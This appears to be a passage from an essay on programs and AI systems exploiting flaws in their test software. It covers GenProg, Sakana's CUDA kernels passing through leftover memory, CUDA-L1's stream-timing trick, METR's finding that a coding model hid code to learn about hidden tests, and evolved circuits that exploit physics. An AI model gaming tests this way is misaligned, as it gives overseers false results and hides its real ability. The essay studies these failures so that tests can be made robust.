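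The second experiment compared each program's output with the ideal output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores although they plainly didn't work. One program had deleted the files, and the test software gave a perfect score when it found nothing to compare. A single deletion was enough to spoil the experiment. It raised every program's score equally, so selection could not favour the program responsible, whereas Tierra's 72etq gained an advantage over its rivals by reserving extra memory.

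In the third case, the researchers limited processor time to stop programs that would otherwise run indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reaches the limit, whereas a limit on elapsed time would have stopped it. In all three cases, the researchers eventually obtained real repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

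### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that searched for faster kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs do most of the computing in AI, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. Sakana compared its kernels with those in PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search in which language models wrote the variants. The models first translated a PyTorch operation into a working kernel. In each later round, they received up to five correct kernels from earlier rounds, ordered from slowest to fastest, and wrote four new ones. The test software compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measured its speed. A kernel that passed by exploiting a fault and seemed very fast would become the best example for the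 next round.

The tasks were the 250 operations of KernelBench, a public benchmark. Sakana advertised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, but the median speed-up was 1.52 on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch, and 1.34 over all 250.

Sakana already knew that its system could exploit the tests. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, writes that the company had thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues had also checked their best kernels for trivial or exploitative code. But outsiders could not reproduce the published speed-ups, and the Twitter user main_horse helped identify a remaining exploit.

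Sakana apologised within days. In a statement quoted by Halfacree, it blamed a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let kernels avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The amended report refers to "a small percentage of cases", but neither document gives a count.

### How a kernel can pass without computing anything

The exploit was probably one that Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later listed among the most common. In that exploit, a kernel computes nothing but passes because the test reads its output from memory that held the reference answer.

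This can happen because PyTorch manages GPU memory through its own allocator. Obtaining new memory from the GPU takes time, so the allocator keeps blocks that are no longer in use and hands them out again. It does not clear them first, since that would also take time and a correct kernel overwrites its whole output block anyway. The exploit would then work like this:

1. The test software runs PyTorch's version of the operation. The allocator reserves a block for the output, and PyTorch writes the right answer there.
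2. The test software copies the answer elsewhere and releases the block. The allocator marks the block as free, but the numbers stay in it.
3. The candidate kernel's program requests an uncleared block of the same size, and the allocator hands back the one it has just received.
4. The kernel writes nothing and returns the block as its output.
5. The test software compares the block with its copy of the answer and finds that they match. The kernel also appears extremely fast.

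The second step is an inference. The allocator would not allocate a block still in use, so the test software must have stored the answer elsewhere or recomputed it.

A kernel can start to benefit from this without any unusual code. Programmers routinely request uncleared memory for output, because a kernel that fills the whole block doesn't need it cleared. If a kernel skips the last few rows by mistake, the old answer remains there and hides the error. Skipping rows also makes the kernel slightly faster, so the search may keep it and build on it.

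One fix is to run the candidate before the reference, so that memory does not yet contain an answer to reuse. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) report that the developers of Kevin, another system for writing kernels, made this change after finding the same reuse of output. Filling free memory with meaningless numbers before each test should also work.

### What remained of the speed-ups

Sakana does not seem to have published a list of withdrawn results. In the abstract of its amended report, it still claims a median speed-up of 1.52 times, and speed-ups of at least 50 times for fused 3D convolutions and multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

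In a later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised search on the 200 easier KernelBench tasks, then examined the tasks and judged nearly 90 of them to be compromised. Without those tasks, the average speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49. The compromised tasks include the diagonal matrix and all four of the middle-level tasks that the February report had highlighted, with speed-ups from 7 to 85.

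But a result on a compromised task can still be correct. A diagonal matrix contains zeros everywhere except along its diagonal. PyTorch's version of the task performs a full matrix multiplication, so with 1,000 rows it does 1,000 multiplications for each number in the output, 999 of them by zero. Sakana's kernel does one and is 51 times as fast. It gives the right answer, but the gain is weak evidence of skill at writing kernels, because a better reference program would also avoid the waste. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose system also wrote kernels for KernelBench, lists a 64-fold speed-up on the same task among its successes.

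Another kernel was 124 times as fast because most of the task's computation has no effect on the output. The task ends by averaging many numbers into one and applying softmax, which converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. A single number always has a share of 1, so the kernel writes 1 directly. Its code still contains the preceding convolution but never uses the result, so the compiler can omit the convolution. Such tasks were later changed in KernelBench.

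Both kernels compute what the task asks for without relying on a memory fault. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore at least partly reflects badly designed tasks, and it cannot show how many of the February kernels had passed by reusing memory.

The September paper introduces a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels with several input sizes and starting values and measures their running time in more than one way. It also avoids tasks whose output hardly changes with the input, since a kernel could pass those by returning a constant. On this benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Some lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not optimised them for.

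Lange and colleagues also used language models to screen kernels before running them. The models classified compilation, memory and numerical errors correctly in 73 to 82 per cent of cases, which is accurate enough to avoid many wasted tests but not to replace testing.

### CUDA-L1: work that the timer missed

In CUDA-L1, the fault was in how the test software measured time. Li and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning on all 250 KernelBench tasks. The reward was PyTorch's running time divided by that of the model's program, so a program that took half as long as PyTorch earned a reward of 2.

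A program sends work to a GPU through queues called streams and carries on without waiting for the GPU to finish. KernelBench placed one time marker in the main stream before the candidate's work and another after it, and measured the time between them. A candidate could put its work into a second stream, which left almost nothing between the markers. If the work took 10 milliseconds and the markers were 0.1 milliseconds apart, the candidate would appear a hundred times as fast as it was.

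The output could still pass the correctness check because, after placing the second marker, the test software waited for all streams to finish. It therefore recorded false running times for programs that gave correct answers.

Of the 250 programs, 82 exploited this, and the overall speed-up was 18. The final system, trained after the repairs, had an average speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. If 18 was an average and the other 168 programs averaged 3.12, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50.

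Li and his colleagues repaired the timer by recording the second marker only after the main stream had waited for every stream the candidate had created. To guard against random timing errors, they also repeated any measurement above 3 on another GPU. This check could not have exposed the exploit, because the same error would have occurred there.

They report three other exploits:

- Some programs returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the test software read it to check the answer, after the clock had stopped. Users on GitHub, a site for sharing code, discovered this. The repaired test checks that the output is an ordinary block of numbers with memory behind it.
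- Some programs made the task smaller, for example by processing fewer inputs at a time.
- Some programs stored their answers by the memory address of the input. When a new input arrived at a known address, they returned the old answer.

Memory reuse probably helped the last of these as well, because an allocator that reuses old blocks will put new inputs at old addresses. The stored answer was computed from different inputs and should fail the check, but Li and colleagues found a few cases in which it was close enough to pass. This is most likely in tasks whose output hardly depends on the input, and Sakana's filter was designed to exclude such tasks.

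The training method may help explain why the timing exploit was so common. One model wrote the programs for all 250 tasks, so once training had reinforced the use of extra streams on one task, the model could use them on others. Li and colleagues reduced the effect of sudden successes by capping the reward after scaling it, and had another model inspect any program whose reward jumped. *CUDA Agent* (2026) replaces the speed ratio with a reward of −1, 1, 2 or 3, so a false hundredfold speed-up can still get the top reward, but no more than the best real result gets.

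Comparing a kernel's measured speed with the hardware's physical limits can reveal a false result before anyone finds the exploit. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, which takes 2 × 4,096<sup>3</sup>, or about 137 billion, operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second, so the task needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to take less time, either it has not done all the work or the timing is wrong. Like the energy accounting that can expose faults in simulated physics, this check catches only impossible results, so a kernel with a false but possible speed-up would pass. The lab calls designing cheat-resistant rewards an open problem and recommends inspecting high-scoring programs by hand.

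### The same quirks in Tierra

Both faults resemble quirks in Tierra. PyTorch's allocator leaves old answers in memory, much as Tierra leaves the code of dead organisms. KernelBench timed one stream instead of all the work, much as Tierra's slicer allotted processor time according to an organism's reserved block instead of its code. In each case, programs gained because the software measured something other than what its designers intended.

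However, 72etq's doubled reservation worked in the only environment it lived in, where it received more processor time and produced real offspring. By contrast, a kernel that returns an old answer succeeds only in the test. In ordinary use, no earlier program has computed the answer, so the kernel returns whatever its memory contains. The stream exploit would not make a program faster for its users either, and it could do harm if another program read the output before the second stream had finished.

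This difference makes faults in a test easier to classify. Sakana and Li's team wanted kernels for use elsewhere, so they could compare the test result with what a kernel did outside the test. Ray had no outside standard for judging 72etq. Li's team also corrected the timer without changing KernelBench's tasks, whereas a change to Tierra's slicer would have changed which organisms were fit.

The outside standard does not settle every case. For example, the diagonal matrix kernel is also faster in ordinary use, but only compared with a wasteful reference program.

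### Test exploitation by coding models in 2026

By 2026, general-purpose coding models were exploiting tests often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts as cheating any behaviour that improves a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies.

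In one task METR describes, the model made intermediate submissions containing concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

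| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures underrates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out would make the model look too capable if it cheated more often on difficult tasks.

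The estimates also differ so widely because few tasks are long enough to estimate a high value precisely. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Without the runs that involved cheating, METR had no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, reflects this lack of data.

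METR instead judged the model's ability from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and the detected rate includes only the cheating that evaluators notice. A lower rate in a later model could mean that it exploits tests less or that it has become better at avoiding detection. METR considers the second possibility plausible, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment. A model that can reason about a test doesn't have to find its faults by chance, as GenProg did when its random changes to code deleted the answer files.

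## How researchers tell a bug from a rule of the world

Unlike GPU programs, digital organisms cannot run outside the software they evolved in, so researchers who find a strange behaviour need other ways to decide whether to fix the software or report a discovery. They can compare the behaviour with the written specification, move it to another implementation, randomise incidental details, check whether quantities that should stay constant do so, or ask whether the behaviour defeats the purpose of the study. All five tests are useful, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

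### Comparison with the specification

A specification is most useful when it exists independently of the code. The laws of mechanics did not depend on Sims's program, so when his leaping creatures violated them, he could be sure that the program was wrong.

Virtual machines rarely have an independent specification. Their manuals mostly describe what the code does and change with it. When Ray rewrote Tierra's virtual processor in 1991, the old code was in effect the specification for the new, so nothing the old code did could be an error. Ray nevertheless saw many weaknesses in its design. A third of the instructions only moved numbers onto or off the stack, one of the four registers had lost its only use, and there were no instructions for input or output. He considered fixing these weaknesses but kept the design, which worked as written. He was still willing to correct code that did not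 do what he had meant, and Tierra's manual asks users to report bugs so that the programmers can remove them.

A specification may also hold only under certain conditions. Engineers describe a digital chip as logic gates whose signals are either 0 or 1, but each gate is made of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. The description is accurate as long as designers avoid certain arrangements, such as uncontrolled loops. A circuit with such an arrangement can behave in ways the description leaves out, even when the chip has no fault.

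### A circuit adapted to one chip

The best-known circuit of this kind comes from Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex. His 1996 paper, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes an experiment in which candidates ran on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which has a grid of cells whose functions and connections can be changed by writing to its memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and the 1,800 bits that configured it were the genome.

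The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, producing 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally include a clock or a capacitor to measure time, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

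Thompson's software loaded each of 50 genomes onto the chip in turn and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. For each burst, an electronic integrator added up the output voltage over time. The score was:

score = 1/10 × |k<sub>1</sub> × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k<sub>2</sub> × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

Before the main experiment could work, Thompson had to set the constants k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> about 0.7 per cent apart, because the integrator in his measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. With equal constants, a circuit that merely connected its input to its output got a small positive score, and the population could not evolve beyond it.

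In each generation, the software kept the best genome and replaced the other 49 with offspring, which had 2.7 mutations on average. The best circuit of the first generation produced a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied the input to the output. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which had taken two to three weeks.

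To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the circuit. A program then held randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1 and left them that way if the score did not fall. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect individually, but holding several of them constant together noticeably reduced performance. To test these cells, he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

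The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used that cell's output. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution, the chip's case was at 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. When Thompson heated it to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the faster tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the case fell to 23.5°C, the output for the slower tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

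Thompson tested whether the circuit depended on that particular piece of silicon by loading the final population onto another part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population again contained a perfect circuit. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced its behaviour.

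Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over the full 10-degree range to which the population had been exposed, and made only brief errors at the two temperatures he tried outside that range. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, which is true in a sense but makes the circuit sound more fragile than it was.

Testing a behaviour on another implementation shows whether it depends on the details of the first one, but not whether those details are errors. Thompson's circuit performed worse when it was moved, even though the chip had no fault and every effect the circuit used was real physics.

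### An oscillator that was partly a radio

Paul Layzell ran a similar experiment with transistors. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a board on which software could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. The aim was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, in this case at 25 kilohertz. As in Thompson's experiment, the circuit had no capacitors to provide the timing.

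Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell found that he had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was:

score = amplitude + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − |target − average frequency|)

The second term rewarded a frequency that was steady and close to the target. Circuits with an output frequency at or below 60 hertz scored only for amplitude. Layzell chose this limit to exclude the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply, so he had anticipated one signal that might enter the circuit from outside.

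Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial for radio waves from nearby computers, and the circuits amplified them. The amplified signal was steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment, and some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. He suspected that current was flowing to ground through the oscilloscope, so he simulated the circuit with a resistor in its place, and it worked. Transfer to a new implementation was especially informative here because adding one suspected detail showed what the circuit had been relying on.

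That approach did not always succeed. In one case, oscillation stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The circuit worked again when Layzell reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if the software set the board's switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell think the circuit depended on some initial condition, such as a stored electric charge. Replacing the transistors of a successful oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

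Although the radio circuits resulted partly from a score that rewarded noise, Bird and Layzell regard them as a rare example of a device acquiring a new sense rather than a failure, much as gill bones in fish later became part of the mammalian ear. They argue that a simulation could not produce a new sense in this way because programmers have to specify in advance how the environment can affect a sensor.

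Their argument is convincing for radio waves, which affect a simulated circuit only if someone has programmed them. But programmers also create interactions they did not foresee. Ofria had not meant the fixed inputs in his Avida test to reveal anything, yet his organisms evolved to respond to them.

### Rewriting or replacing a virtual machine

Researchers can also test an exploit by moving the digital organisms to a new implementation, but the result depends on what the programmers preserve. If an exploit survived the 1991 rewrite of Tierra, that would not show whether it relied on a bug, because Ray had deliberately reproduced the original's quirks.

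Changing the virtual machine deliberately can be more informative. In *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, Bryson and Ofria (2013) made many changes to Avida's processor, such as increasing the number of registers from three to as many as 16, separating input from output, and adding new kinds of jumps. They tested each design with 200 populations in each of seven environments, which rewarded different skills, such as performing logical operations, sorting numbers or following a winding path.

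Separating input from output substantially improved results in most environments, as did letting organisms specify more precisely which registers an instruction used. Some changes were harmful, but most had no systematic effect. This suggests that the general problem-solving ability of Avida's populations does not depend on one particular instruction set.

Bryson and Ofria's comparison is weaker evidence about exploits. They compared whole sets of populations, so an exploit that evolved in two or three of the 200 would hardly have affected the result. All their designs also ran on versions of Avida, so they could all have shared a quirk in, for example, how it divided processor time.

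### Randomising incidental details

In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers at Sussex, proposed a way to stop the controllers from relying on a simulator's quirks. He divided a simulation into two parts. The base set contains the real-world features that the robot needs for its task and that the simulator models, such as how the robot's sensors respond to a wall. Everything else is an implementation aspect, which exists only because of how somebody wrote the simulator.

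Jakobi's method randomly varies the implementation aspects from one trial to the next. If a simulator always starts a robot at the same angle, a controller can succeed by making a fixed series of turns. If the starting angle varies, that series fails in most trials, and selection favours controllers that use the sensors instead. The simulator also varies the base set slightly, because its model of the real sensors is never exact, and a useful controller has to tolerate small errors.

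Robotics researchers now use a related technique called domain randomisation. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects in simulated images with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions, then used it on images from a real camera. The idea is that if the simulated scenes vary enough, the network can handle real images as one more variation.

Thompson proposed a similar approach for his circuits, testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and with different supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly on the others. Since the chips could run in parallel, testing on all of them would take no longer than testing on one.

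Researchers can randomise a detail without first knowing whether anything is exploiting it, though they do have to think of the detail. Layzell excluded mains hum, but he had no reason to vary the radio signals from nearby computers or the state of a colleague's soldering iron. Even randomising the right detail may not be enough, as Ofria found in Avida.

The technique can also eliminate legitimate behaviour. Bird and Layzell note that many organisms in stable environments are efficient specialists, and that general solutions evolve only where conditions vary. A desert plant may die in a rainforest, for example, but its dependence on dry conditions is not an exploit. An experimenter who varies a feature is deciding that organisms should not be able to depend on it, so Jakobi's method can enforce the distinction between the base set and the implementation aspects but cannot determine which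 features belong to each.

### Quantities that should not change

Researchers can find a fault by checking conserved quantities, even if nobody suspects its cause. Yaeger's graph of food energy in PolyWorld is one example, and a similar check would have exposed the fault that Sims's twitching swimmers exploited.

Checking whether a quantity is conserved is useful only if the designers intended it to be conserved. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek world, agents moved without pushing against anything, so a momentum check would have flagged every ordinary step, as well as when an agent surfed on a box. Tierra is even less suited to such checks, because its closest equivalent to physical energy is processor time, which the slicer creates for every turn.

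More loosely, researchers also suspect a bug when a result seems better than the problem allows. This happened to Babak Hodjat when he tested EC-Star, which spreads evolutionary search over many computers. The task was to evolve rules for a multiplexer, a device that uses an address to select which of several input lines to pass on. According to Lehman and colleagues, EC-Star produced solutions with too few rules to do the job.

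Hodjat's team expected to find a bug in how the software calculated scores, so they tested a solution on every possible input. It was correct every time. They then found that the solution relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated the rules. A multiplexer with two inputs shows how this can save rules:

1. If the address is 0 and the first input is 1, output 1.
2. If the address is 1 and the second input is 1, output 1.
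3. Output 0.

The third rule would often be wrong by itself, but it works here because the engine reaches it only when neither of the other two applies. If every rule had to be correct on its own, this multiplexer would need four rules, and one with four inputs would need eight instead of five. Lehman and colleagues do not print EC-Star's evolved solutions, so this example is not one of them.

The calculation that made the solution seem impossible wrongly assumed that the engine's rules worked independently. The physical limits on a GPU's speed are a safer reason for suspicion because they don't depend on an assumption about how the program is written. Hodjat's team could settle the matter by testing every possible input, since a multiplexer has a limited number of them. A multiplexer with two address bits and four input lines has only 64 possible inputs, whereas nobody can test a walking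 robot in every possible situation.

### Whether the behaviour defeats the purpose

In practice, the purpose of a study often decides the matter. Lehman and colleagues group their anecdotes into badly specified fitness functions, unintended debugging, results that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. Behaviours that depended on similar details of an implementation appear in all four groups:

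| Case | What it depended on | Category |
|---|---|---|
| EC-Star's short solutions | The order in which a logic engine evaluated rules | Exceeded expectations |
| Thompson's circuit | Physical peculiarities of one chip | Exceeded expectations |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Errors in the calculation of motion | Unintended debugging |
| Punch's overlapping carbon atoms | A gap in an energy formula | Badly specified fitness function |
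| Krcah's swimmer with a useless fin | Mutations that could not delete body parts | Convergence with biology |
| Avida's doubled genomes | A loop that tested only every second copy | Convergence with biology |

Peter Krcah evolved swimming creatures with a fin that began as a large block and got in the way of swimming. His software could not remove a body part, so later mutations shrank the block to the minimum size and moved it to where it interfered least. Lehman and colleagues compare the fin to a vestigial organ, although it persisted only because of a limitation in the code. That limitation would have counted as a bug if Krcah had been looking for the fastest possible swimmer.

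Two robot experiments show the role of purpose even more clearly. In one, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how well the arm could move a small box without grasping it. The search found movements that struck the box in just the right way to force the gripper open, so the arm could then hold the box. In the other, researchers looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet on the ground for different fractions of the time. They assumed it could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but it turned over and walked on its elbows.

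Both robots satisfied a restriction in a way the researchers had not considered. Lehman and colleagues classify the gripper as unintended debugging and the elbow-walking as a valid solution, seemingly because the gripper undermined an experiment about a disabled hand, while the elbow-walking added one more gait to a collection. Lehman and colleagues say their anecdotes fit the categories only roughly, so individual placements may not reflect a strict rule.

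Judging a result by the system's purpose can lead researchers to dismiss it because it doesn't answer their original question, although this approach is sensible for someone who needs a working product. Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon built Aevol to study how the order of genes evolves. Their results on gene order did not hold up, and the only clear pattern was that genome size depended on the mutation rate. Knibbe thought this was trivial until she mentioned it to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret. He was surprised that the pattern included the non-coding part of the genome, which no model had predicted. Aevol had reproduced a known relationship in microbes, whose genomes are smaller where mutation rates are higher.

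Another Aevol result was nearly lost because a student thought it was an artefact. Researchers evolved organisms that secreted a molecule that helped their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for making it. Most populations quickly lost their secretion genes, but a few consistently kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, found that the surviving secretion genes overlapped with genes essential for metabolism. Both sets of genes used the same stretch of DNA, read in different ways, so a mutation that stopped secretion would usually have damaged metabolism too.

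Frénoy had not heard of overlapping genes and assumed they were an uninteresting quirk of the software. At a lab meeting, his colleagues told him such genes also exist in nature. This resemblance to biology is strong evidence because, unlike that of Avida's doubled genomes, it includes the mechanism as well as the outcome.

### Real evolution in simulated physics

Ray regarded Tierra's instruction set and operating system as the physical environment of its organisms. On this view, a quirk that affects reproduction is as much part of that environment as the rules he intended. An engineer who wants a robot controller or a faster program has good reason to disagree, because the result has to work where the quirk is absent.

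Lehman and colleagues regard digital evolution as real evolution, not merely a simulation of it, because it has replication, variation and differences in reproductive success. But they also describe exploits of simulated physics as undesirable and welcome them mainly because they help researchers find bugs.

The two views are compatible if we distinguish what a program does from what it represents. A Tierra organism really copies itself, and 72etq left more offspring because it reserved extra memory. One of Sims's creatures only represents an animal swimming in water. Selection among his creatures was also real, so the experiment can be sound evidence about evolution, even though their twitching showed nothing about how an animal could swim.

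Attila Egri-Nagy and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire went further than Ray and let the instruction set itself evolve. *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms* describes their system, Physis, in which each genome begins with a description of the organism's own processor. The description lists the registers and other storage, then defines each instruction as a combination of basic instructions. The virtual machine builds this processor, then uses it to run the rest of the genome. One hand-written ancestor had 78 places in its genome, of which 8 described the processor's structure, 52 defined its instructions and only 18 contained the program that copied the organism.

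Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv ran five experiments that rewarded organisms only for copying themselves and five that also gave them processor time for doing calculations. The definitions of the instructions changed greatly, especially in the second set. The structure of the processor hardly changed, and the original design never fell below 90 per cent of the population. Organisms also began to execute parts of their descriptions, which removed the boundary between the description and the program.

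In Physis, mutations can alter a badly designed instruction, so it is not necessarily a permanent rule of the world. But the basic instructions are still fixed, so the question of what counts as a quirk now applies to them, and organisms evolved to exploit one. The ancestor measured its length by counting its way round its circular genome. Some descendants instead used a basic instruction that subtracts one and wraps around at the end of the genome. In a genome of 78 places, subtracting one from zero gives 77, which is almost exactly the genome's length. Together with other improvements, such shortcuts reduced the work needed for a first offspring from 857 processor cycles to about 500.

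### Quirks behind published results

Sakana's kernels are a clear example of published results that people later traced to a quirk. Others found the fault quickly because the company had published runnable code and a claim that was easy to check.

Misevic and his colleagues might have overstated how much more modular their sexual populations of digital organisms were if reviewers had not questioned the submitted data.

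Lehman and colleagues describe no case in which researchers withdrew a published finding about digital evolution because of a quirk in the software. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because few people would answer a call for anecdotes with a retraction. Researchers usually publish only the experiment they ran after making repairs, so readers seldom learn which behaviours they removed as bugs, or how they decided that the behaviours they kept were not bugs.
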